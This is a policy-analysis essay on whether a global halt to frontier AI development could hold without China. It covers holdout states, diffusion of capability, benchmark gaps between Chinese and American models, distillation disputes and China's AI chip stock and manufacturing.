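Some proposals would give this power to many states. One version would move most of the world's frontier compute into a few secure sites under an international organisation, which could cut off access to the machines. Member states could monitor the sites themselves, use collective off-switches and, in an extreme case, intervene alone. European countries could start such a coalition, leave membership open and announce in advance, in deliberately vague terms, what would lead them to act.

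This would address a weakness of the two-power version, in which every other country has to trust the United States and China to stop each other. A member could also act if the organisation itself began to abuse its machines. But giving more states the right to intervene would create more chances of a false alarm, and more governments might use that right to settle other quarrels. The scheme also assumes that chip production stays concentrated in a few hands, but its supporters expect China to become less dependent on foreign chips in the coming years. If China kept its machines outside the shared sites, the members would again have to rely on denying it chips or threatening to attack.

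*U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast with McGuire as its guest, suggested that a more familiar model, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, might guide talks on AI safety in two or three years. That too would be an agreement that China would have to sign.

Whether anyone could keep China below the dangerous level against its will depends on the answers to these questions:

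- How far are Chinese developers from the frontier, and how fast would they advance if there were no new American models to learn from?
- How many AI chips does China hold, how many can it make without foreign tools, and how many can it rent abroad?
- How quickly can its researchers reduce the compute that a given capability requires?
- Would the United States and the other countries that supply chips and chipmaking tools keep up an embargo for decades, despite Chinese retaliation and the losses to their own companies?
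- Could foreign intelligence services recognise a dangerous Chinese project while there was still time to stop it?
- Could an attack set such a project back by years without starting a war, and would Beijing believe that anyone was prepared to try?

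## The argument that China is not the decisive state

Those who want China's consent and those who would proceed without it both treat a halt as depending on China. Other writers argue that it depends on the United States, because American companies are ahead and set the pace. Another argument is that no single state is decisive, because methods improve and models spread until many countries, or even companies, can reach any given level of capability.

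### The United States as the pivotal holdout

The United States fits the definition of a pivotal holdout better than China does. American companies are the closest to the dangerous level, if anyone is close. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) put the American advantage in compute at about ten to one, while ChinaTalk cites a ratio of 16 for the top companies. An embargo on the United States would require Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea to withhold chips, chipmaking machines and memory from the country they rely on for military protection, and American companies would still have the chips they already own. Attacking American data centres would be at least as dangerous as attacking Chinese ones. The United States is also already refusing in public, since Trump has ruled out a slowdown.

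The effects of a US halt are harder to predict. In the hopeful case, Chinese companies would no longer have new US models to follow, and Chinese leaders would lose their main reason to race.

ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that Chinese companies gain from following American ones. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour add that American companies publish key techniques, guard their secrets poorly and lose employees to Chinese competitors. An American halt would close most of these channels.

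The claim about motives draws heavily on the work of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge. In a 2025 article in The Wire China, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued that China was not racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and its leaders had not made AGI a national target but wanted AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see a race between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

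Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), which draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, offers more evidence. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 commits only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not tried to centralise the country's compute, which a state-led AGI programme would require. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

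American behaviour may also influence what China wants. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) agrees that China does not yet seem bent on racing, and warns Washington against provoking it. Transformer gives an example from a 2025 conference in Shanghai, held just as the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". One Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

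### Whether China would take the lead

An obvious objection is that a close follower can become the leader. Chinese companies would catch up within a year or two, even if losing American help doubled or tripled the six months that Scher and colleagues allow for this. Having nobody to follow would then slow them down, but nothing would make them stop.

Some Chinese companies have the ambition to continue if the United States halts. Leahy and Alfour point out that Alibaba openly pursues superintelligence, and Transformer reports that the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have said they want to build AGI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that China is ahead in spreading AI through its society but denies that China has given AGI a lower priority. If the race is mainly between companies, Chinese companies would still compete with each other after an American halt.

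The evidence about Beijing's aims also comes from a period when China was in second place and short of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it would make little sense for them to bet everything on scale. A government that is cautious for this reason might become bolder if its main rival stopped.

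PauseAI, a volunteer movement, proposed in PauseAI (2024) that individual countries, above all the United States, should pause immediately, but it did not expect any country to hold back for long while others continued. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* acknowledges that the first AGI might then come from an uncooperative country. In its *FAQ*, PauseAI answers "what about China?" by saying that China regulates AI more strictly than almost anyone and that a controlling government has more reason to fear an uncontrollable technology. It adds that China was the only country to raise the possibility of a pause at a UN Security Council meeting on AI safety. These are reasons to think China might sign a treaty, which PauseAI says it must, but they are weak evidence that it would stop without one, since strict rules for chatbots do not limit how much compute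 a developer may use.

ControlAI's *How to Help* argues that the first country to build superintelligence would gain only "the dubious honour" of causing a global catastrophe. Leahy and Alfour therefore favour a national ban on superintelligence even if no other country adopts one. But they oppose a purely American ban on new data centres, because computing power has military and economic uses that the United States alone would be giving up. They prefer agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined, and write that a plan that leaves adversaries free to build superintelligence "cannot prevent ASI" (artificial superintelligence). In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, ControlAI's chief executive, Miotti (2026), wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then form a coalition that would use export controls and sanctions against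 anyone outside who tried to build it.

These writers argue that a halt cannot start without the United States and that American restraint would make China easier to persuade, but none of them claims that an American stop would be enough. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* presents the disagreement as a comic dialogue in which a supporter keeps explaining that he wants a mutual pause and his opponent keeps mistaking it for a unilateral one. The supporter argues that China has an incentive to negotiate because it is losing. That incentive would shrink as China caught up, so an American stop would work better as a short opening offer than as a standing policy.

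### The diffusion argument

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner explains why controlling a few leading states might not be enough. She observes that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of reproducing any given capability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Rules against a fixed capability therefore have to cover more people every year, whereas rules for the frontier apply to a few enormous projects. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion because soil contains traces of it.

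The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nuclear nonproliferation is at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. Even so, enforcement has taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of advanced developers grows.

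Training costs can fall a long way. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, cost around $43,000 to train, and that an equivalent now costs about $73. That is nearly 600 times less, though the drop may reflect cheaper computing as well as better methods. PauseAI expects that training a potential superintelligence will eventually cost a few thousand dollars or less. Miotti thinks that within a few years the resources required could become too small to monitor. China's signature would then only prolong the halt, because other countries and eventually private groups would become able to break it.

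Toner does not take her argument this far. Her essay is about terrorists and other malicious users, and she says it does not apply to the frontier or to AI systems taking over. She thinks export controls could realistically limit how many countries or companies can build the largest clusters. To counter misuse, she proposes preparing defences after a dangerous capability first appears and before it spreads. There would be no such interval if the first superintelligence were itself the catastrophe.

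MIRI replies that costs fall this fast because the frontier keeps advancing, and a halt would stop that advance. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is none to distil and no proven method to follow. Because the agreement also restricts research, anyone cheating would have to hide all the preparatory work as well as the final training run, and avoid disruption.

MIRI's reply is a good answer to the problem of a secret project inside the coalition, but it is much weaker if China stays out, because Chinese researchers could work openly. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had set the global standard for open-source models, and they thought Beijing was unlikely to withdraw its support for such releases. If these companies kept publishing after the United States had stopped, every other holdout could use their models and methods for free. MIRI's reply therefore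 works only if China joins, or at least stops publishing. China would be the main source of whatever spread, so it matters more than the diffusion argument seems to imply.

Diffusion would also take time. Suppose that a smaller holdout can use China's methods as soon as China does, and that China has *R* times as much compute. With *a* again standing for the yearly improvement in methods, the smaller state reaches any given level later than China by

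years = log *R* / log *a*

A state with a hundredth of China's compute would reach the dangerous level about four years after China if methods improved threefold a year, and about 11 years after if they improved 1.5-fold. This delay doesn't depend on how much compute the dangerous level requires, but it would be longer if China kept its methods secret. So even if many states could eventually defeat a halt, China could probably do so years before most of them.

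*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers a different reply. It argues that a country that understood the danger would want to join the ban and help enforce it. That may be so, but each additional country capable of building a superintelligence is another government that has to understand the danger.

### How the answers differ by country

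The table applies the four questions about holdouts to both views. A "middle power" here means a rich country without its own frontier developer. The entries are inferences, because none of these writers set out their case in this form.

| State | View | Could it reach the dangerous level? | Without foreign supplies? | Could it withstand pressure? | Would others leave if it refused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
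| China | US is pivotal | More slowly without American work to follow | Not soon | Yes | Perhaps not, if it isn't racing |
| China | No state is decisive | Yes, before most others | More easily each year | Yes | Yes |
| United States | US is pivotal | Yes, probably first | For a while, with the chips it has | Yes | Yes |
| United States | No state is decisive | Yes, probably first | More easily each year | Yes | Yes |
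| Middle power | US is pivotal | No | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Middle power | No state is decisive | Eventually | Eventually, with older chips | Yes, if its projects become too small to find | Yes, once it is a credible threat |

In both views, the United States could defeat a halt. They differ most over the middle power, whose importance would grow from slight to great if frontier AI stopped needing vast clusters.

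### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement among the four positions is about how independent Chinese progress is. If it depends heavily on American models, an American stop would slow China down, and denying China chips would be easier to sustain. Otherwise, the case for needing China's consent is stronger. The best test would be to see how quickly Chinese companies could match a capable American model that they could not use. Anthropic came close to providing such a test in April 2026 when, as Miotti recounts, it withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. But Leahy and Alfour write that unauthorised people gained access to the model and mention a rumour that it had leaked to China, so a quick Chinese equivalent would prove little about whether China can progress independently.

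China's ability to build its own hardware matters more the longer a halt lasts. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI but were pursuing every layer of AI development, from chips to applications. A country can acquire the means to build a superintelligence without intending to build one. Since a government can change its goals faster than it can build chip factories, China's factories are a better guide than its current goals to whether it could defeat a halt ten years from now.

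Another dispute is whether denial could last the decades a halt might need, not just the year or two Amodei wants. The answer depends on how fast methods improve once most of the world's leading researchers are barred from working on them, which nobody has observed.

Finally, a country other than China might become the decisive state. Leahy and Alfour warn that American companies restricted at home could move their data centres to countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and they note that prominent researchers have already founded companies in Israel and France. If such a country could obtain enough chips and resist pressure to close the projects, a halt would need its consent even if China and the United States had both signed.

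## How close Chinese models are to the frontier

If American companies stopped first, China's developers would have to catch up to the level American models had reached, then advance without anyone ahead of them. By most measurements from 2026, China's best models are four to eight months behind the best American ones. It is much harder to judge how fast Chinese developers would advance alone, because they learn so much from American models.

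The most important Chinese start-ups are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Zhipu (also known as Z.ai, which makes GLM) and MiniMax. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi build models alongside much larger businesses. At least Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu say they aim to build AGI or superintelligence, which gives them a motive to go beyond the frontier if a halt froze it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

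Most of these companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough chips can download, run and modify. The leading American developers mostly keep theirs closed and sell access. Researchers therefore often gauge China's progress by comparing open models with closed ones.

### The gap in months

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks, into a single capabilities index. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), run their own tests. UK AISI published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The last two rows of the table come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

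| Measured by | What they compared | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, general index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five fields | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
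| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI borrowed its method from the statistics of school exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI used the results to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, then looked up when an American model had first reached DeepSeek's level. V4 Pro performed much like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, was far ahead of both. On CAISI's scale, its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's.

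UK AISI tested the models on 70 short cyber tasks and a simulated attack on a company network, whose 32 steps might take a human expert 20 hours. On the short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the simulated attack, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The gap had narrowed since 2025, when it was six to ten months for most of the year. But UK AISI warned that this did not show whether open models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen.

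The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was well behind the leading American models in a joint British and American test on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. The leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2. CAISI cautioned that its estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability was less certain than the others because it came from this one benchmark.

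The most recent general ranking is less favourable to China than the measurements from spring. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index of model intelligence with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Kimi K3 had ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Some of the later drop may be due to tests that Artificial Analysis had recently added, on which Chinese models do worse.

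Trump claimed in September that the US lead was a year or more, and added that some people say two years, CBS News reported. A year is about twice the lead that most of these tests show. The widest gap Epoch has found since 2023 was 14 months, but no 2026 measurement in the table exceeds eight months. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months, according to 80,000 Hours.

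Other figures make China look almost level with the US. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of June scores that put the gap at 6%, down from a usual 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave around 3% in October. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives 2.7%, based on which answers users prefer. The size of the gap depends on how hard the test is. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro scored 97% on a mathematics contest where GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on a private test that involved rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

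### Why the measures disagree

Developers can tune a model to well-known tests or publish only its best results. V4 Pro looked about two months behind the frontier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI committed in advance to a set of tests, including some that are not public, and found a lag of about eight months. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison published on the forum LessWrong in May, similarly found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost half.

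SPAR (2026), a research mentoring programme, compared developers' own scores with independent ones and found the developers' scores about five percentage points too high on average, with no significant difference between Chinese and American companies. Interconnects, a newsletter on language models, argues that CAISI's choice of benchmarks has a huge effect on the estimated gap. It adds that both CAISI and Epoch test coding with simple tools, while the models learned to code with more elaborate ones.

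Poor hosting can make an open model look worse than it is. People who run private benchmarks often use an outside company to host an open model, to keep their questions from its developer, and that company may run the model badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro on chips it rented itself and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

Estimates based on models that outsiders can test understate the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason, which would bring Epoch's average to about nine months.

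For a halt, the most important disagreement is about what a gap in months means. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. The usual figures measure the first, and the two can differ a lot when the leader has just made a jump. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated in June that GLM-5.2 matched an American model only 3.4 months older, but the best American model was already nine points higher on the Artificial Analysis index.

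Epoch AI puts Chinese models four months behind the frontier, which corresponds to eight points on the index. It also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a Chinese developer would need about seven months to gain eight points.

### How much progress is borrowed

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is the most disputed way of borrowing. DeepSeek showed how well it works by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on answers from its own reasoning model, R1. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a hard American mathematics contest. None of the distilled models matched that, but one that uses nearly as many parameters per token as R1 solved 72.6%. The smallest solved 28.9%.

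American companies accused Chinese ones of doing this to their models in February 2026. OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and disguised their access through other companies' servers, according to Just Security. Anthropic then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Toner (2026), testifying to the US Senate, put the scale at more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million interactions. About 13 million of the interactions came from MiniMax, mostly to improve coding. Toner also noted that the companies considered this a breach of their terms of service, which is a matter of contract. In September, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign of 151 million exchanges and Xiaomi of harvesting its customers' coding sessions, ChinaTalk reports.

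The US government has adopted the accusation. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the country's cybersecurity agency jointly accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It also found that American firms were helping to supply Chinese companies with training data, which is ordinary trade.

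Several of the leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their gains, according to Tom's Hardware. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai described the response as commercial, saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using a forum founded for safety research to act together against Chinese competitors. The Chinese side has a point about motives, since the detailed evidence comes from companies that compete with the accused, and Anthropic also lobbies for tighter export controls. But these motives don't give us reason to think that the accounts did not exist.

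It is harder to tell how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that it brings faster and larger gains than independent work and saves their scarce compute. Once one Chinese company has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can distil from that company instead. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged the impact of the campaigns disclosed in February to be "very mixed". Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argued in July that large Chinese firms need distillation much less than start-ups do because they have plenty of their own data. As evidence, it noted that Anthropic had not caught any large firms distilling, but Alibaba was accused of it two months later.

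Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the most careful attempt at an answer, examines how companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute keep up. It finds weak evidence that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Developers can get enough data, since about four billion tokens (word fragments) are enough to distil R1 and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But a model also has to learn by trial and error, so its developer must build the practice tasks and pay for the training. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress estimates that distillation lets Chinese developers make up about 6.5 months of the 13-month lead that America's compute should give it.

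Chinese companies have also invented methods of their own. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which compresses the record of earlier text that a model keeps in memory. It also developed group relative policy optimisation, which trains a model by having it answer one question several times and rewarding the answers that beat the group's average. DeepSeek published both methods, so American companies can copy them and the gap does not necessarily narrow.

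Borrowing and invention have together greatly reduced the compute Chinese developers need. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as Grok 4, released six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP to train it, about an 86th of Grok 4's total. Epoch suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, but even GPT-5, which scored slightly higher, used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. The compute needed for a given capability may therefore fall faster than the estimated threefold a year in a country that still has better models to copy.

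### What would happen if the frontier froze

Unless American companies cut off access during a halt, Chinese developers could keep distilling existing American models while those models were no longer improving. Distillation would help less as the Chinese models caught up, because training a model on another model's answers does little once the two are equally good.

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to make distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and flagging suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests distillers are collecting 90% to 99% less data, but it expects them to find workarounds. ChinaTalk notes that customers who use a model to write software must still see the model's code and actions. Coding ability is therefore the hardest to protect, and it is also the ability a developer would most want for automating AI research.

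The time a follower needs to reach the dangerous level can be split in two:

years = *G* / *v*₁ + *D* / *v*₂

*G* is the gap between the follower and the frozen frontier, and *v*₁ is the follower's speed while it catches up. *D* is the distance from the frozen frontier to the dangerous level, and *v*₂ is the follower's speed when nobody is ahead. With Epoch's gap of eight points and a speed of 14 points a year, catching up takes seven months. If China lost all American help on the first day, catching up would take longer, but probably not much more than the 13 to 14 months ChinaTalk estimates for a China without that help.

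Beyond that point the answer depends almost entirely on *D* and *v*₂. Suppose the dangerous level is 14 points above the frozen frontier, which is a year's progress at the recent pace. If China kept up this pace alone, it would reach that level about a year and seven months after the halt began. At six points a year it would need almost three years. If the dangerous level were 70 points above the frontier, China would need about five and a half years at the faster pace and 12 years at the slower one. These figures assume that index points will keep their current meaning, which is doubtful, but they show why a gap of four months or eight makes little difference to a halt meant to last for decades.

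Models without step-by-step reasoning have improved by six points a year on Epoch's measure. OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024, and several other developers followed within months, some with several times less compute. Knowing that an idea works saves a follower most of the failed experiments. A Chinese company at the frontier would have to find the next idea as important as reasoning models itself. *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives a reason to expect this to be slow: testing ideas takes compute, and the Transformer design behind modern language models, the scaling laws that predict their performance and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

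Chinese companies also have weaknesses in the later stages of training, where models practise specialised tasks. Qian writes that China's industry for supplying these tasks and data is at a very early stage, so Chinese developers still buy them. If the coalition banned American suppliers from selling to Chinese developers, the developers would have to build a replacement.

On the other hand, six points a year may be too pessimistic. Chinese developers already know how to build reasoning models. MiniMax and Zhipu use more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they already do the kind of work that a leader has to do. Once Chinese developers had models as capable as the best American ones at the time of the halt, those models could also help with their research. Their progress would also depend on how much compute they could add. Most still depend on Nvidia chips, although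 DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's Ascend processors. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend processors.

Open publication would make a Chinese lead harder to contain. Developers can monitor how customers use a closed model and withdraw it, but they cannot recall an open one, and users can easily remove its safeguards. Epoch showed in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet distributed into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The House committee found that Chinese open models were already widely used across the American economy, often without anyone keeping track. If China overtook the countries in the halt and kept publishing its models, companies in those countries could download models more capable than any they were allowed to build. Chinese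 companies might stop publishing for reasons of their own, and Alibaba has shown signs of preferring closed releases.

A partial test of China's independence began this autumn. Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in other Asian countries around the time that American developers strengthened their defences against distillation. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips, and Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could grow to nine months. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, had already said that it might be widening. If the gap approaches 13 or 14 months during 2027, Chinese developers were relying heavily on outside help, though it will be hard to tell whether losing American chips or models slowed them more. If it stays near seven months, they can do more alone than the accusations imply.

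## How many AI chips China has and can make

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned enough AI chips for several training runs the size of Grok 4's. The chips Huawei has made in 2026 probably have about as much computing power in total as that stock. But most of them contain either foreign memory or a slower Chinese substitute. If the members of a halt stopped supplying China, its ability to train models would depend on how long its existing chips lasted and how well its factories could make every part themselves.

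### The chips China already owns

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about 25%. Epoch estimated how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold. It used company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own research on large data centres to work out who had bought them. For China, it counted the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers had bought. The total leaves out smuggled chips, computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips from smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon.

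Some sources put China's share at about 15%. They use older data, and Epoch AI finds that the share has fallen over time. They also count differently. For example, a survey of known large clusters in each country misses undisclosed ones, so its percentages may differ from an estimate based on sales. Counting chips instead of computing power makes an even bigger difference. Epoch estimates that in 2026 Huawei is making about a fifth of the chips that it and Nvidia produce together, but less than 4% of the computing power.

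To estimate what China could train, the absolute number matters more than the share. Epoch's count in January put the world total at just over 15 million H100-equivalents, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported. China's 5% would be 750,000. If they all worked on one training run for 100 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform

750,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.6×10²⁷ FLOP

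That is enough for about five training runs the size of Grok 4's, which is estimated at 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch's figures from April put Google at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world's supply, which implies a larger world total of about 20 million. If that total is right, China had about a million, enough for seven such runs.

Both results are upper bounds on what the counted chips could do in 100 days. Blablová and Rahman (2025) pointed out in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that dozens of Chinese developers share the country's chips and that many of the chips are running models for users. Large clusters of Huawei chips have also tended to run far below their rated speed. Chinese companies train on a tiny fraction of the total. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, took about a 450th of the 2.6×10²⁷ FLOP calculated above. A government determined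 to build a superintelligence could requisition chips from other companies, but its engineers would then have to make several generations of Nvidia and Huawei hardware work together.

Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. If Chinese customers bought all of them and retired no older chips, they would own about 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Nvidia's output for 2026 is about 23 million, so China's share of the world's computing power has probably fallen again even though its stock has roughly doubled.

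### Designing and printing the processor

Chinese companies can design usable AI chips, though not the best ones. Huawei's most powerful chip in 2026, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, and Epoch expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. Cambricon, a smaller designer, sells chips that are popular with ByteDance, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

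Huawei aims to double its chips' performance with each of the next two generations. It has moved the next one, the Ascend 960DT, forward by nine months to the first quarter of 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* in the state-run Global Times. Huawei's software has been harder to fix. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The software would probably improve faster under an embargo, because Chinese developers with no alternative would find and fix more of its faults.

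A contract manufacturer then has to make the processor. In China this is mainly SMIC, whose best processes are in what the industry calls the 7-nanometre class. A smaller number generally means that more transistors fit into the same area, though it no longer refers to the size of any particular part. SMIC's latest process, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

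SMIC is behind mainly because export controls keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of China. EUV machines can print very fine patterns onto a silicon wafer in a single pass. SMIC's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines need several passes for the finest patterns, which slows production, raises its cost and creates more chances for error. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reported on a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with N+3. SMIC had packed the transistors more densely than before, but the chip was still much less efficient than foreign ones.

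Some of the processors on every wafer do not work. The share that do is called the yield. Blablová and Rahman cited reports that SMIC's yields were below 50%, compared with 90% for TSMC's chips of the same class. Yield also depends heavily on the size of the die, the single piece of silicon that holds the circuit. If defects are scattered evenly across a wafer,

yield = e^(−*D* × *A*)

where *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the area of the die. In an example from Epoch, 70% of phone processors with an area of 137 mm² work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² AI processors would.

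This helps explain why Huawei switched to smaller dies. Its main chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 mm² each, many of them made by TSMC. The Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, has two of about 400 mm². With the defect density in Epoch's example, the yield would rise from 18% to 35%. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get over three times as many good dies per wafer. But each die has less room for transistors, so Huawei gave up some performance per chip to make more chips.

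Analysts disagree about whether SMIC has enough factory capacity. Patel and colleagues estimated that it could process 45,000 wafers a month with its advanced methods by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They concluded that SMIC would no longer hold Huawei back, and that it could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. But *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described SMIC's advanced capacity as a more immediate limit on China than its chip design skills. SMIC's factories, including those for older kinds of chips, ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*.

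These accounts are compatible. SMIC may have enough capacity for all the Ascend chips Huawei can find memory for, but not enough to also supply Huawei's 14 competitors and the phone industry. A government that put AI first could give Huawei some of the capacity now used for phones. Huawei is also building its own chip factories and spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024.

### Chinese lithography machines

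If foreign suppliers withdrew completely, SMIC would need to maintain its DUV machines and eventually replace them. Chinese companies have made some progress on replacements. For its 7-nanometre-class chips, SMIC needs immersion DUV machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that China had begun to produce its own immersion machines and was moving towards limited commercial use. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Global Times) reported in November that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment claims its simpler dry machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on Chinese production lines.

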